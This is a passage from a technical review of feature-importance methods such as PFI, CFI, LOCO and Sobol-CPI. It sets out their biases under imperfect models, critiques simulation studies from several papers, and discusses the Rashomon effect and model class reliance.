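Weak features can reverse the comparison. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, half of CFI differs from population LOCO by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{LOCO}_j \times \mathcal{E}},$$

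where $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess risk of the full model. This limit shrinks with the importance of the feature, whereas the error of LOCO can be as large as the excess risk of either model. For a feature with a population LOCO of 0.01 and models with an excess risk of up to 0.04, half of CFI must lie between $-0.01$ and 0.03, while LOCO can lie anywhere between $-0.03$ and 0.05. When both models may have the same excess risk, CFI has the tighter guarantee if the feature's importance is smaller than that excess risk.

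Paillard and colleagues extend the argument to PFI under their assumption that the joint density is bounded away from zero. The cancellation is exact only if the feature is independent of the others. Otherwise, the model's error on shuffled rows can differ from its error on real ones. In König's example of two nearly identical features, shuffling one raises the model's mean squared distance from the optimum from 0.01 to 2. The density assumption bounds the ratio of the shuffled-row error to the real-row error, so PFI approaches its population value as the model improves, but the bound can be very loose when features are strongly correlated.

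### Two chances to recognise an irrelevant feature

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the distribution from which to redraw $X_j$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that CFI still approaches zero for an irrelevant feature if the sampler approaches the correct conditional distribution, even if the model is poor. CFI also approaches zero if the model stops relying on the irrelevant feature, because replacing it with anything then makes no difference. They call this property double robustness.

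For squared loss, they give a formula for the error. Let $\tilde X$ be the data with $X_j$ redrawn correctly and $\tilde X'$ the data with $X_j$ redrawn by the estimated sampler. For an irrelevant feature, the expected CFI is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(\tilde X) - \hat f(\tilde X'))^2\bigr] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*(\tilde X) - \hat f(\tilde X))(\hat f(\tilde X) - \hat f(\tilde X'))\bigr].$$

Both terms contain the difference between predictions for correctly and incorrectly redrawn data. This difference is small if the sampler is accurate or if the model hardly uses $X_j$.

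In the second process, suppose the analyst redraws $X_2$ by regressing it linearly on $X_1$ and shuffling the residuals. The slope is zero, so this amounts to an ordinary shuffle of $X_2$. With the optimal model $x_1^2$, CFI is still 0 because the model ignores $X_2$. With the linear model and a sampler that uses a flexible regression, CFI is also 0, because the regression captures $X_1^2$ and only $U$ changes. But with the linear model and the linear sampler, CFI is 2, because linear regression misses the same nonlinearity in both tasks.

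Reyero Lobo and colleagues write that generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, easily satisfy the condition on the model because the coefficients of irrelevant features tend to zero. They do if the model is correctly specified, but in the second process the coefficient of the irrelevant $X_2$ tends to one half.

When the sampler and the model are both accurate, their errors multiply in the bias of CFI. Suppose the features are normal, $Y$ is linear in them, and the analyst fits the sampler and the model on separate samples. The squared coefficient of an irrelevant feature and the squared error of the sampler are then both of order $1/n$, so CFI has a bias of order $1/n^2$. LOCO has a bias of order $1/n$ because the full regression has one more coefficient to estimate than the reduced one. The extra coefficient raises the full model's excess risk by about $\sigma^2/n$,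 so the LOCO of an irrelevant feature is slightly negative on average.

This advantage depends on the features being easier to model than the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect this to be common, for example when all the features come from the same measuring device. Unlabelled data can also help, since fitting the sampler doesn't require $Y$. If the features have a complicated joint distribution and the outcome depends on them in a simple way, LOCO may be the easier method.

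### Correcting CFI to estimate the same quantity as LOCO

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also propose Sobol-CPI, which estimates population LOCO without training a reduced model of $Y$. It averages the full model's predictions over $m$ redraws before computing the loss, as one version of CFI does, then multiplies the resulting CFI by $m/(m+1)$ to remove the factor of $1 + 1/m$. With one redraw, Sobol-CPI is half of CFI.

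The choice of $m$ involves a trade-off, which becomes clear if we repeat the expansion for $m$ redraws from the correct distribution. Before the correction, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[2\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f^*, \hat f \mid X_{-j}\bigr) - \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Bigr)\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat f \mid X_{-j}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches population LOCO minus the average conditional variance of $\delta$ given $X_{-j}$. In this limit, the error is quadratic in the model error, as it is for LOCO. With the model $0.9\,x_1 + x_2^2$, the score of $X_1$ rises from 0.9 with one redraw towards 0.99 as the number of redraws grows.

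For an irrelevant feature, the covariance is zero, but the variance term remains unless $m = 1$. For example, if $Y$ is independent of $X_1$, the model $\hat f(x) = x_1$ has a score of 0 with one redraw and close to $-1$ with many. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore recommend few redraws for deciding which features matter and many for measuring how much. For measuring importance, they prove that Sobol-CPI is as precise in large samples as any estimator can be, but the proof requires the errors of both the model and the sampler to shrink at about the $n^{-1/4}$ rate. Paillard and colleagues' objection to that rate therefore applies here too.

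### When the sampler is inaccurate

Double robustness covers only irrelevant features. For a relevant feature, a bad sampler distorts both CFI and Sobol-CPI even if the model is optimal. In the second process, the optimal model is $x_1^2$. Given $X_2$, positive and negative values of $X_1$ are equally likely, so a perfect regression of $X_1$ on $X_2$ predicts zero everywhere. The residuals therefore equal $X_1$, and shuffling them destroys its link to $X_2$. The resulting CFI is 4, while the correct value is at most 2. Sobol-CPI with many redraws is 2 instead of at most 1. This sampling method fails because it assumes that $X_1$ is a function of $X_2$ plus independent noise, and more data can't correct that.

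More flexible samplers avoid this assumption but need tuning. In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues train a random forest to classify rows as real or synthetic, generate better synthetic rows from its leaves, and repeat until the forest can no longer distinguish real rows from synthetic ones. They then treat the features as independent within each leaf and redraw $X_j$ from the leaves that match the other features.

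Leaf size determines the kind of error. With large leaves, the sampler loses much of the dependence between features, so the redraw resembles an ordinary shuffle and a test may flag too many irrelevant features as important. With very small leaves, the redrawn values are close to the original ones, so the loss hardly changes and the test misses relevant features. If the sampler always returns the original value, CFI is zero for every feature. Blesch and colleagues present leaf size as a way to choose a measure between conditional and marginal importance. For inference about conditional association, however, intermediate settings introduce bias of unknown size.

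The sampler also determines whether a test of CFI is valid. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the loss in each test case before and after one redraw. If the feature is irrelevant and the sampler is exact, the original and redrawn values are interchangeable, so the loss is as likely to rise as to fall by any given amount. The test uses only the signs and ranks of the changes, so it remains valid when all the changes are tiny, and it doesn't require splitting the test data or an accurate model of $Y$. With an estimated sampler, the false positive rate can exceed its nominal level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of the whole redrawn column. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. Small errors in individual rows can add up over thousands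 of test cases, so the sampler needs to be more accurate when the test set is larger.

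## Simulations in which the true process is known

Researchers cannot observe the excess risks in the previous section's formulas in real data. In a simulation, they write the data-generating process themselves, so the loss-optimal model and the population importance follow from the equations. They can then calculate the error of a fitted importance score as its distance from the population importance.

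### Sixty features, two of them relevant

Zhao and Williamson simulated 1,000 cases with 60 independent standard normal features. The outcome is 0 or 1, and only two features affect its probability:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2X_1 - 2X_2)}}.$$

The paper's formula has a plain exponential here, which would give probabilities above 1, but using the logistic function instead reproduces the paper's value for the true importance. Under squared loss, the population LOCO of $X_1$ is 0.0710, or 28% of the variance of $Y$. By symmetry, $X_2$ has the same value. Zhao and Williamson repeated the simulation 200 times and counted how often a nominal 95% interval for $X_1$ contained 0.0710.

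They tested two forms of LOCO described earlier. The refitting procedure estimates the risks of the full and the reduced model on separate halves of the data. The minipatch procedure here averages 500 small models, each trained on a random 80% of the cases and 80% of the features. The strong, middle and weak forests in the table have 200, 100 and 50 trees, with minimum node sizes of 20, 100 and 300 cases. The typical error is the root mean squared error over the 200 runs.

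| Procedure | Learner | Mean estimate (truth 0.0710) | Mean standard error | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Logistic regression | 0.0720 | 0.0114 | 0.015 | 88% |
| Refitting | Linear regression | 0.0619 | 0.0241 | 0.029 | 90% |
| Refitting | Random forest, default | 0.0592 | 0.0069 | 0.014 | 57.5% |
| Minipatch | Logistic regression | 0.0692 | 0.0054 | 0.006 | 92% |
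| Minipatch | Linear regression | 0.0588 | 0.0079 | 0.016 | 58.5% |
| Minipatch | Random forest, strong | 0.0540 | 0.0039 | 0.018 | 8% |
| Minipatch | Random forest, middle | 0.0496 | 0.0037 | 0.022 | 0.5% |
| Minipatch | Random forest, weak | 0.0363 | 0.0030 | 0.035 | 0% |

Logistic regression has the right form for this process, and its estimates are nearly unbiased. However, its intervals cover the true value less often than they should, mainly because the standard errors are too small. When the model was refitted, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.015 across runs, while the average standard error was 0.011.

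Linear regression is misspecified, because a straight line cannot follow a probability that levels off at 0 and 1. Yet its coverage under refitting was 90%, compared with 57.5% for the forest. Most of this gap comes from the width of the intervals. Both learners underestimate the importance by about 0.01, and 200 runs are too few to tell which has the larger bias. But the linear intervals extend 0.047 on either side of the estimate, while the forest's extend only 0.014, which is hardly more than its bias. The forest's typical error is half that of linear regression, so an analyst with one data set would usually get a better estimate from the forest but a much more misleading interval. Under the minipatch procedure, the forests do worse on every measure.

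### Why the forest falls short at this sample size

Both procedures evaluate their models on fresh cases, so the average error of a LOCO estimate equals the average excess risk of the reduced model minus that of the full model. With unlimited data, linear regression fits a slope of 0.24 on $X_1$ and $-0.24$ on $X_2$, so its LOCO for either feature is $0.24^2 = 0.0576$. The full linear model has an excess risk of 0.0148 and the reduced one 0.0014, so the LOCO has an error of $0.0014 - 0.0148 = -0.0134$, which more data would not remove.

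A forest has no such floor, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. But it has to learn both the shape of the curve and which of the 60 features matter from 1,000 cases. Forests usually offer each split a random subset of the features. If the subset has 20 of the 60, a common default for regression, neither relevant feature is available at 44% of the splits, and the tree has to split on noise. A tree also predicts the average outcome in each leaf, which flattens the curve where the probability changes quickly. The optimal prediction without $X_1$ is easier to estimate because it is a flatter function of a single feature, so the reduced forest has less excess risk than the full forest. Under refitting, the difference was about 0.012, a tenth of the lowest attainable risk of 0.12.

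Excess risk depends on the model fitted to a given sample, while flexibility is a property of the model class. As the sample grows, the forest's error should shrink while the linear model's stays near $-0.013$. Tuning also matters. The weak forest, limited to a handful of splits per tree, recovers about half of the true importance.

### Intervals for the learner instead of the process

The strong forest's intervals also usually miss the feature's importance to forests, as distinct from its importance to the process. Zhao and Williamson calculated a reference value for each learner from large simulated samples. For linear regression the value is 0.0571, close to the 0.0576 derived above, and the minipatch intervals contain it in 86.5% of runs. For the strong forest it is 0.0690, and the intervals contain it in only 11% of runs.

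The second result provides little evidence about learner importance, which was defined earlier for samples of a given size. The average estimate over 200 runs, 0.0540, estimates learner importance for minipatch forests trained on 1,000 cases. The value of 0.0690 probably describes forests trained under other conditions. Learner importance at 1,000 cases can therefore be a quarter below population importance, even for a learner that would approach the truth with more data.

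Researchers with one data set face another difficulty, because they have to imitate new samples by resampling the one they have. Ewald and colleagues report that Molnar and colleagues widen their intervals for learner-PFI because the refitted models share part of their training data. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose $m$ refits give scores with variance $\tau^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

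$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right),$$

but the usual formula, the sample variance of the scores divided by $m$, estimates only $\tau^2(1-\rho)/m$. With 15 refits and a correlation of 0.3, the true standard deviation is 2.7 times the estimated one, and a nominal 95% interval covers learner importance only about half the time. Adding refits makes the coverage worse, because the estimated variance goes to zero while the true variance never falls below $\rho\tau^2$.

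### Finding the right groups with the wrong values

Zhao and Williamson's other simulation has 2,000 cases and 800 features in 14 overlapping groups. The outcome depends on 120 features, each of which belongs to at least two of the first three groups. The learner is logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

Both procedures separated relevant from irrelevant groups almost perfectly. Under both, the intervals for the three relevant groups lay entirely above zero in all 500 runs. For each of the other eleven groups, this happened in at most 1.6% of runs.

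The values are less accurate. The paper gives no true importance for the groups, but the printed equations imply about 0.10 for each of the first three. Refitting gives 0.052 to 0.054, about half of that. The minipatch procedure gives 0.080 for each, but in every case it is estimating the joint importance of all 120 relevant features, which is about 0.135. This is because the procedure counts a model as trained without group 1 only if the model contains none of that group's features, and since the three groups overlap, such a model contains nothing from groups 2 and 3 either.

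The minipatch scores of the irrelevant groups are slightly negative, between $-0.005$ and $-0.002$, which the sampling scheme can explain. Each small model receives five groups. In the models without a given irrelevant group, all five come from the other 13, so these models include a relevant group more often. The reduced prediction, which uses only these models, therefore has more signal than the full one.

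### An accurate model that credits irrelevant features

Ewald and colleagues built a process with five features to test their interpretation rules. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ are independent standard normal variables, and

$$X_2 = X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_4 = X_3 + \varepsilon_4, \qquad Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The paper gives the noise as 0.001 for $\varepsilon_2$ and 0.1 for the other two, without saying whether these are variances or standard deviations. They must be standard deviations, at least for $\varepsilon_Y$, because the better model's mean squared error on test data is 0.0103, and no model could get that far below a noise variance of 0.1.

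Two models were trained on 7,000 cases, and the scores were computed on another 3,000. A linear regression with all pairwise interactions, which contains the true function, had a test $R^2$ of 0.9966, and a random forest with default settings had 0.9937. Most scores matched the theory. LOCI and the conditional SAGE value function assigned importance to $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, the features with a marginal association with the target. PFI assigned none to $X_3$, which is correct for a loss-optimal model because $X_3$ does not improve prediction once $X_4$ is available.

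The exception was the regression, the more accurate model. It contains the term $0.36\,x_1 - 0.36\,x_2$, although neither feature is related to $Y$. On real rows the two parts nearly cancel, so the term adds only about one ten-millionth to the risk, but shuffling breaks the cancellation, as in König's example. This term alone gives $X_1$ a PFI of $2 \times 0.36^2 = 0.26$, about 6% of the PFI of $X_4$. The marginal SAGE value function gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ negative scores for the same reason. The forest's scores don't show this problem.

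Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is an estimation problem, since population PFI is zero for both features. They also say that the example violates their assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others. The first point is right, but the second is wrong because $X_2$ has noise of its own, however small. The regression will therefore converge to the correct coefficients, but extremely slowly. With 7,000 cases, the standard error of the coefficient on $X_2$ is about 1.2, so getting 0.36 was rather lucky. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million cases. A guarantee for large samples is therefore little help here, and the problem can't be detected from the $R^2$ of 0.9966.

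### A relevant feature that the plot hides

Ewald and colleagues also state that $X_5$ is the only feature associated with $Y$ given all the others, and they count it as a success that CFI and LOCO identify $X_5$ alone. By their own equations, $X_4$ is associated too. $Y$ depends on $X_4$, and $X_3$ reveals $X_4$ only up to the noise $\varepsilon_4$. The population values are

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_4 = 0.1^2 \times \mathbb{E}[(1 + X_5)^2] = 0.02, \qquad \mathrm{LOCO}_5 = \mathbb{E}[(1 + X_4)^2] = 2.01.$$

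The paper plots each score relative to the largest one, so the bar for $X_4$ is about 1% as high as the bar for $X_5$ and looks like zero. But $X_4$ still matters for prediction, because the lowest attainable mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.03 without it.

The regression can measure so small an effect better than the forest can. The regression's excess risk is about 0.0003, negligible next to the importance of $X_4$, 0.02. The forest's excess risk is about 0.009, nearly half of that importance, although its $R^2$ is only 0.003 lower than the regression's.

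### Permuting correlated features

Warnings about permutation and correlated features go back to at least 2007, but early studies mostly documented the bias without explaining it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, traced it to extrapolation. Their paper is the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. It simulates ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, with

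$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $X_6$ is irrelevant. The features are independent except for $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose dependence the authors vary. For an optimal model, the PFI of each feature is its squared coefficient divided by 6, whatever the dependence. $X_1$ to $X_5$ should therefore tie at 0.167, below $X_9$ at 0.24.

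With independent features and 2,000 cases, a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression all ranked the features in this order. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, linear regression kept the order, but the forest and the network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and often above $X_9$. Hooker and Mentch computed most of these scores on the training data, which can inflate them. But the forest's out-of-bag scores, which come from testing each tree only on cases it did not train on, had the same bias toward $X_1$ and $X_2$.

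A variation lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, so both should have ranked below $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, and used sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. When the correlation was weak, the bias disappeared in the larger samples. When it was strong, the average rank of the two features moved towards the correct value of 4 but never fell below 5.

A smaller example shows the mechanism. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus a little noise, and let $X_2$ be irrelevant but strongly correlated with $X_1$. The 200 training cases lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled cases fill the whole square. Some shuffled cases therefore land in the empty corner where $X_1$ is large and $X_2$ is small. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. Any leaf that covers this corner must extend to the diagonal to contain training cases, and those cases may have both features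 large or both small. In trees where both are small, shuffling $X_2$ changes the prediction drastically, so an irrelevant feature looks important. The forest averages both kinds of tree, which biases its predictions in the corner.

Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from this process, the networks agreed where there were data and disagreed elsewhere, so the error in any single network's PFI comes mainly from variance. In both examples, population PFI exists because every combination of values is possible, but the models have too few cases in the corners to learn the function there.

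Linear regression kept the right order because its PFI depends only on the squared coefficient and the variance of the feature, and the coefficients could be estimated well. Even with the correlation parameter at 0.9, $X_1$ varies enough independently of the other features for a standard error of about 0.02. In the example of Ewald and colleagues, the standard error is 70 times as large, and linear regression fails. Its success in this simulation also depends on the true function being linear.

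Hooker and Mentch then tried four alternatives on data sets of 200 cases: CFI, LOCO, and two methods that retrain the model after shuffling or redrawing the feature. All four gave similar rankings for all three learners, and all four ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ lower when the features were correlated. The lower rankings are correct for what these methods measure, because $X_2$ can then replace most of $X_1$. The population LOCO of $X_1$ is at most 0.017 in that case, compared with 0.083 for $X_3$. For CFI, Hooker and Mentch drew $X_1$ from its exact conditional distribution, which would be unknown in a real analysis.

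### Does training filter out irrelevant features?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested their argument that a well-trained model stops using irrelevant features. They simulated eight settings, six for regression and two for classification, with up to 100 features and correlation parameters of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 where the design allowed. They trained learners ranging from linear regression and single trees to boosting, neural networks and an ensemble of all the others. In the smaller settings they added TabICL, a network pretrained to make predictions for new tables.

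Irrelevant features had a negligible PFI in almost every case. Under strong correlation, they had small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, well below those of the relevant features. These results support the argument for many common learners, and the neural network scores fit Hooker and Mentch's finding that the predictions of such networks vary away from the data.

The evidence is weaker than the number of settings suggests. One of the three settings the paper illustrates is the Friedman benchmark, a standard test function with independent features, so shuffling cannot cause extrapolation there. Another has 100 features, seven of them relevant, with correlations that fade with distance. Only 13 of the 93 irrelevant features are directly next to a relevant one, so an average over all 93 can hide a problem in those 13. The tests also do not show how accurate PFI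 is for relevant features, where Hooker and Mentch found the largest errors.

### Methods that share a target

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also compared twelve scores on one process to see whether methods with the same population target agree. The ten features are normal with correlation $0.6^{|i-j|}$ between features $i$ and $j$, numbered from 0, and

$$Y = X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7 X_8.$$

The simulation uses 5,000 cases and at least 50 repetitions of the analysis. The main learner is gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

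LOCO, rescaled CFI, Sobol-CPI and the last SAGE surplus all target the total Sobol index, and they gave similar values even though some refit the model, some redraw the feature and some average it out. The refitting methods varied more from run to run, and the version of LOCO that fits the full and reduced models on separate parts of the data varied most. The scores still grouped by target in samples as small as 100 cases. Replacing boosting with a forest gave the same overall pattern with somewhat lower accuracy. This is good evidence that the choice of target explains much of the disagreement between methods, at least when the learner is reasonably accurate.

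Conditional SAGE, its value function and LOCI gave positive scores to features that add no information about $Y$ beyond the other features. The paper treats this as a defect, but these scores also count information that a feature shares with the others. $X_2$ is not in the equation for $Y$, but it explains 23% of the variance of $Y$ on its own because it is correlated with $X_0$ and $X_1$. $X_4$, which is in the equation, explains 21% on its own. A ranking by marginal association should therefore put $X_2$ above $X_4$, even though the population LOCO is 0 for $X_2$ and 1.44 for $X_4$.

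With the forest, LOCI also gave negative scores to some relevant features, which is a real error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suspect misspecification or unstable training. Overfitting is a likely cause, because a forest of deep trees with only one continuous feature behaves much like the nearest-neighbour model described earlier and can predict worse than a constant.

### The author chooses the truth

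One simulation is enough to refute a general claim. The example of Ewald and colleagues shows that a test $R^2$ above 0.99 does not guarantee a correct PFI. A favourable result supports a much narrower conclusion, because it may depend on a match between the learner and the simulated process.

Logistic regression came out best in Zhao and Williamson's comparison because they generated the outcome with a logistic function of a weighted sum. If they had used $2X_1^2 - 2X_2^2$ inside the same function, the best logistic and linear regressions would have given zero importance to the only two features that matter, as the straight-line regression did in the first example. The forest, which came last in the original comparison, could have detected them. Hooker and Mentch's linear regression would fail in the same way if the effects of their features were symmetric curves instead of straight lines.

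Simulation designers also choose how much noise to add. Hooker and Mentch kept it low, at about 1% of the variance of $Y$, to make the bias easier to see. Noise is less than 1% of the variance in the example of Ewald and colleagues, and the printed equation for the twelve-score comparison has none. Estimation error grows with noise, so learners that look nearly optimal in these studies may be much further from the optimum on noisier medical or social data. Zhao and Williamson's first process is the noisiest of the four, with even the best model explaining only 52% of the variance, and the forest's intervals failed on it.

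Ewald and colleagues acknowledge that simulations lack the complexity of real data, and that researchers can dispute what the true importance is even when they know the process. A researcher can make a simulation more realistic by giving it the same features and sample size as the data at hand, and a similar level of noise. But the researcher must still specify the relation between the features and $Y$, and if it comes from a fitted model, the simulation will favour learners of the same kind.

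## Comparisons of model classes and of equally accurate models

An analyst with real data has to choose a learner without knowing the data-generating process. Most theorems about importance scores assume a loss-optimal model, which suggests using the most accurate learner available. Ewald and colleagues understand why analysts would do this but are unsure whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra complexity.

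### The most accurate learner available

Williamson and colleagues estimate importance with a "super learner", a kind of stacked ensemble. The analyst trains several candidates, such as a linear regression, a random forest and boosted trees, and collects each one's predictions for cases outside its training data. The super learner is a weighted average of the candidates, with the weights chosen to predict these cases as accurately as possible. Automated machine-learning systems such as AutoGluon follow the same principle.

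Averaging helps because the candidates make different errors. Let $\mathcal{E}(f)$ be the excess risk of a model $f$, and let $\bar f = \sum_k w_k f_k$, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Under squared loss,

$$\mathcal{E}(\bar f) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{E}(f_k) - \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_k(X) - \bar f(X))^2\bigr].$$

The average therefore improves on its typical member by exactly the amount the members disagree. It may still be worse than the best member, but the weights can then shift towards that member.

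A strong learner is useful even to someone who plans to interpret a simpler model. Test data can be used to estimate the difference between two models' excess risks, because the same noise affects both, although they can't determine either model's excess risk alone. In Ewald and colleagues' five-feature simulation, the forest's test error was 0.0086 higher than the regression's. An analyst could conclude, without knowing the data-generating process, that the forest's excess risk is at least that large, apart from sampling error.

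Besides the computational cost, Ewald and colleagues worry that such ensembles usually contain almost unconstrained interactions among many features, and that nobody has properly analysed how this affects importance scores. The formulas for imperfect models explain part of the effect. In the first example, where the optimum is $x_1 + x_2^2$, suppose the fitted model adds a false interaction, $0.3\,x_1x_2$. Its excess risk is then 0.09, and with optimal reduced models the LOCO of each feature is too low by the same amount, as it would be for any other error of that size. CFI doesn't change, because the false term is uncorrelated with the true effect of either feature.

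PFI is more vulnerable when features depend on each other. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are irrelevant and differ only by noise of variance 0.01, all the features have a variance of about 1, and $X_3$ is independent of both. Adding the term $(x_1 - x_2)\,x_3$ to an optimal model raises its risk by only 0.01 but gives $X_1$ a PFI of about 2. The same kind of error can occur in a linear model, as in König's example, but a linear model has fewer terms to combine. With 20 features, it has 20 terms, while pairwise products add another 190 and three-way products another 1,140. Interactions are therefore most worrying for PFI and marginal SAGE, which use predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur.

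### When a simple model is the better choice

Paillard and colleagues observe that researchers who study biological mechanisms often prefer to read the coefficients of a linear model or the rules of a decision tree. A coefficient can be easy to read without being true of the process, but simple models also have the statistical advantage of fewer parameters to estimate. With 20 features, a linear regression has 21 coefficients, and a regression with all squares and pairwise products has 231. In large samples, each coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the excess risk, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, the 210 extra coefficients add about 2.1% of the noise variance, so the linear regression predicts better if leaving out the squares and products adds less error than that. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is above 20%.

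However, lower risk doesn't make every importance score more accurate. The larger regression spreads its error over many coefficients, and the error shrinks as data accumulate. The linear regression's error is concentrated in the features with curved effects or interactions, and more data don't remove it. A simple model is therefore a good choice if subject knowledge supports its form, as in Zhao and Williamson's simulation, where logistic regression had the right form by construction.

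Without such knowledge, the analyst can train a flexible learner to predict the simple model's residuals. In the first example, the linear fit leaves the residual $X_2^2 - 1 + \varepsilon$. A forest could predict part of it from $X_2$, which would show that this feature matters even though the regression scored it at zero. If the flexible learner cannot predict the residuals, the simple model may be adequate, or the sample may be too small to reveal what the model misses. Ewald and colleagues expect that machine-learning researchers will need more checks of this kind to exclude misspecified models, because several models can have similar accuracy but different explanations.

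### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Statisticians named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Strong correlation between features is a common cause. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise has variance 1, and let $X_2$ be a standard normal feature that has a correlation of 0.95 with the standard normal $X_1$. The excess risk of the model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ is

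$$(\beta_1 - 1)^2 + 1.9\,(\beta_1 - 1)\beta_2 + \beta_2^2.$$

The models whose risk is at most 5% above the minimum have an $R^2$ between 0.475 and 0.5, but their coefficient of $x_1$ ranges from 0.28 to 1.72. One of them is roughly $0.28\,x_1 + 0.68\,x_2$, which relies mainly on the irrelevant feature $x_2$. The PFI of $X_1$ ranges from 0.19 to 5.7 across these models, while the population value is 2.

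Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, found a similar problem in models of neural activity. They generated artificial recordings from a known process and fitted models that describe the activity as noisy motion across a landscape, in which valleys represent stable states. The shape of the landscape is the scientific hypothesis, and because the process was known, they could compare each fitted shape with the true one. During training, the models first reached the correct shape and then developed false details, but accuracy on validation data hardly changed. Choosing the model with the best validation score gave the correct landscape for some data sets and a false one for others.

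Genkin and Engel did not compute importance scores, but the same mathematics applies. Small model errors have only a second-order effect on the risk, which helps analysts estimate LOCO but also makes the risk a weak guide to the function itself. They propose comparing models of equal complexity from different data samples and keeping the details that recur. This removes errors that vary between samples, but not an error that every sample produces, such as the linear regression's zero for $X_2$ in the first example.

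### Model class reliance

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) reports the range of a feature's importance across all accurate models in a class, instead of choosing one. The analyst fixes a model class, a reference model and a margin, and considers every model in the class whose risk exceeds the reference model's by no more than the margin. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest importance in this set. If the upper end is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the feature, whereas a high lower end means that they all do.

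Fisher and colleagues define importance as the risk after shuffling divided by the risk before it, so a value of 1 means no reliance. They note that many of their results remain similar for the difference between the two risks, which the examples here use. They also define a version based on CFI.

For the CFI version, the formulas for imperfect models give the exact range if the class contains all functions and the reference model is optimal. With a margin $m$ and squared loss, half of CFI ranges over

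$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j \pm \sqrt{\mathrm{LOCO}_j \times m},$$

where $\mathrm{LOCO}_j$ is the population value. The lower end is above zero only if $\mathrm{LOCO}_j$ is larger than $m$. This makes sense, because dropping a feature from the optimal model costs exactly its LOCO. If that cost is within the margin, at least one accurate model does without the feature. In the correlated example, $X_1$ has a LOCO of 0.0975 and the margin is 0.05, so the range is 0.03 to 0.17. With a margin of 0.1, the range would include zero, although $X_1$ is the only feature that affects $Y$.

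The range contains the population value if the class contains the loss-optimal model, since no reference model can have a lower risk. Fisher and colleagues write that analysts "may hope" for a weaker condition, that the feature has the same importance in at least one accurate model in the class as it does in the data-generating process.

In the first example, $X_2$ has a PFI of zero in every linear model, so the range is the single point zero, however large the margin, and excludes the population value of 4.

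A range can also exclude zero for an irrelevant feature. Suppose $Y = X_1^2 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2$ is a noisy measurement of $X_1^2$. The PFI of $X_2$ in a linear model is then $4\beta_2$, where $\beta_2$ is its coefficient. If the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 and the margin is 10% of the best linear model's risk, the PFI lies between 1.1 and 2.9. Every accurate linear model therefore relies on $X_2$, but the loss-optimal model does not use it. The range would include the true value of zero only if the margin were at least 50%. A narrow range means that the accurate models in the class give the feature similar importance, which may not reflect the process.

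A richer class can remove this error, but it also contains more models, which widens the PFI range. If shuffling creates impossible rows, the range has no upper limit in a class of all functions, because models that agree on the real data can make any predictions for those rows.

Finite data widen the range further. To guarantee an outer limit, Fisher and colleagues enlarge the margin by

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

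where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the losses of a model and the reference model on one case, and $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of error. For classification error, $B$ is 1. With 1,000 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula adds 0.09, so an analyst interested in models within one percentage point of the reference would have to search all models within ten. There is a further allowance for error in the importance scores themselves. Fisher and colleagues concede that the resulting intervals are too wide for practical use. They treat the theory as support for the estimated range and use a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, to measure its sampling variability.

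Finding the two ends of the range is an optimization problem. Fisher and colleagues can solve it for linear regression, with or without a penalty on large coefficients, and for kernel regression, which bases its predictions on similarity to a set of reference points. They leave it unsolved for neural networks. A researcher who wants the range may therefore have to give up some of the most flexible models.

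### From a range to a distribution

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, show how unstable the range can be. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from one data set of 124 cases and computed the Rashomon set for each. The sets varied in size from ten models to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from $-0.1$ to 0.33, which suggests that a model can be accurate without the feature. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every accurate model relies on it.

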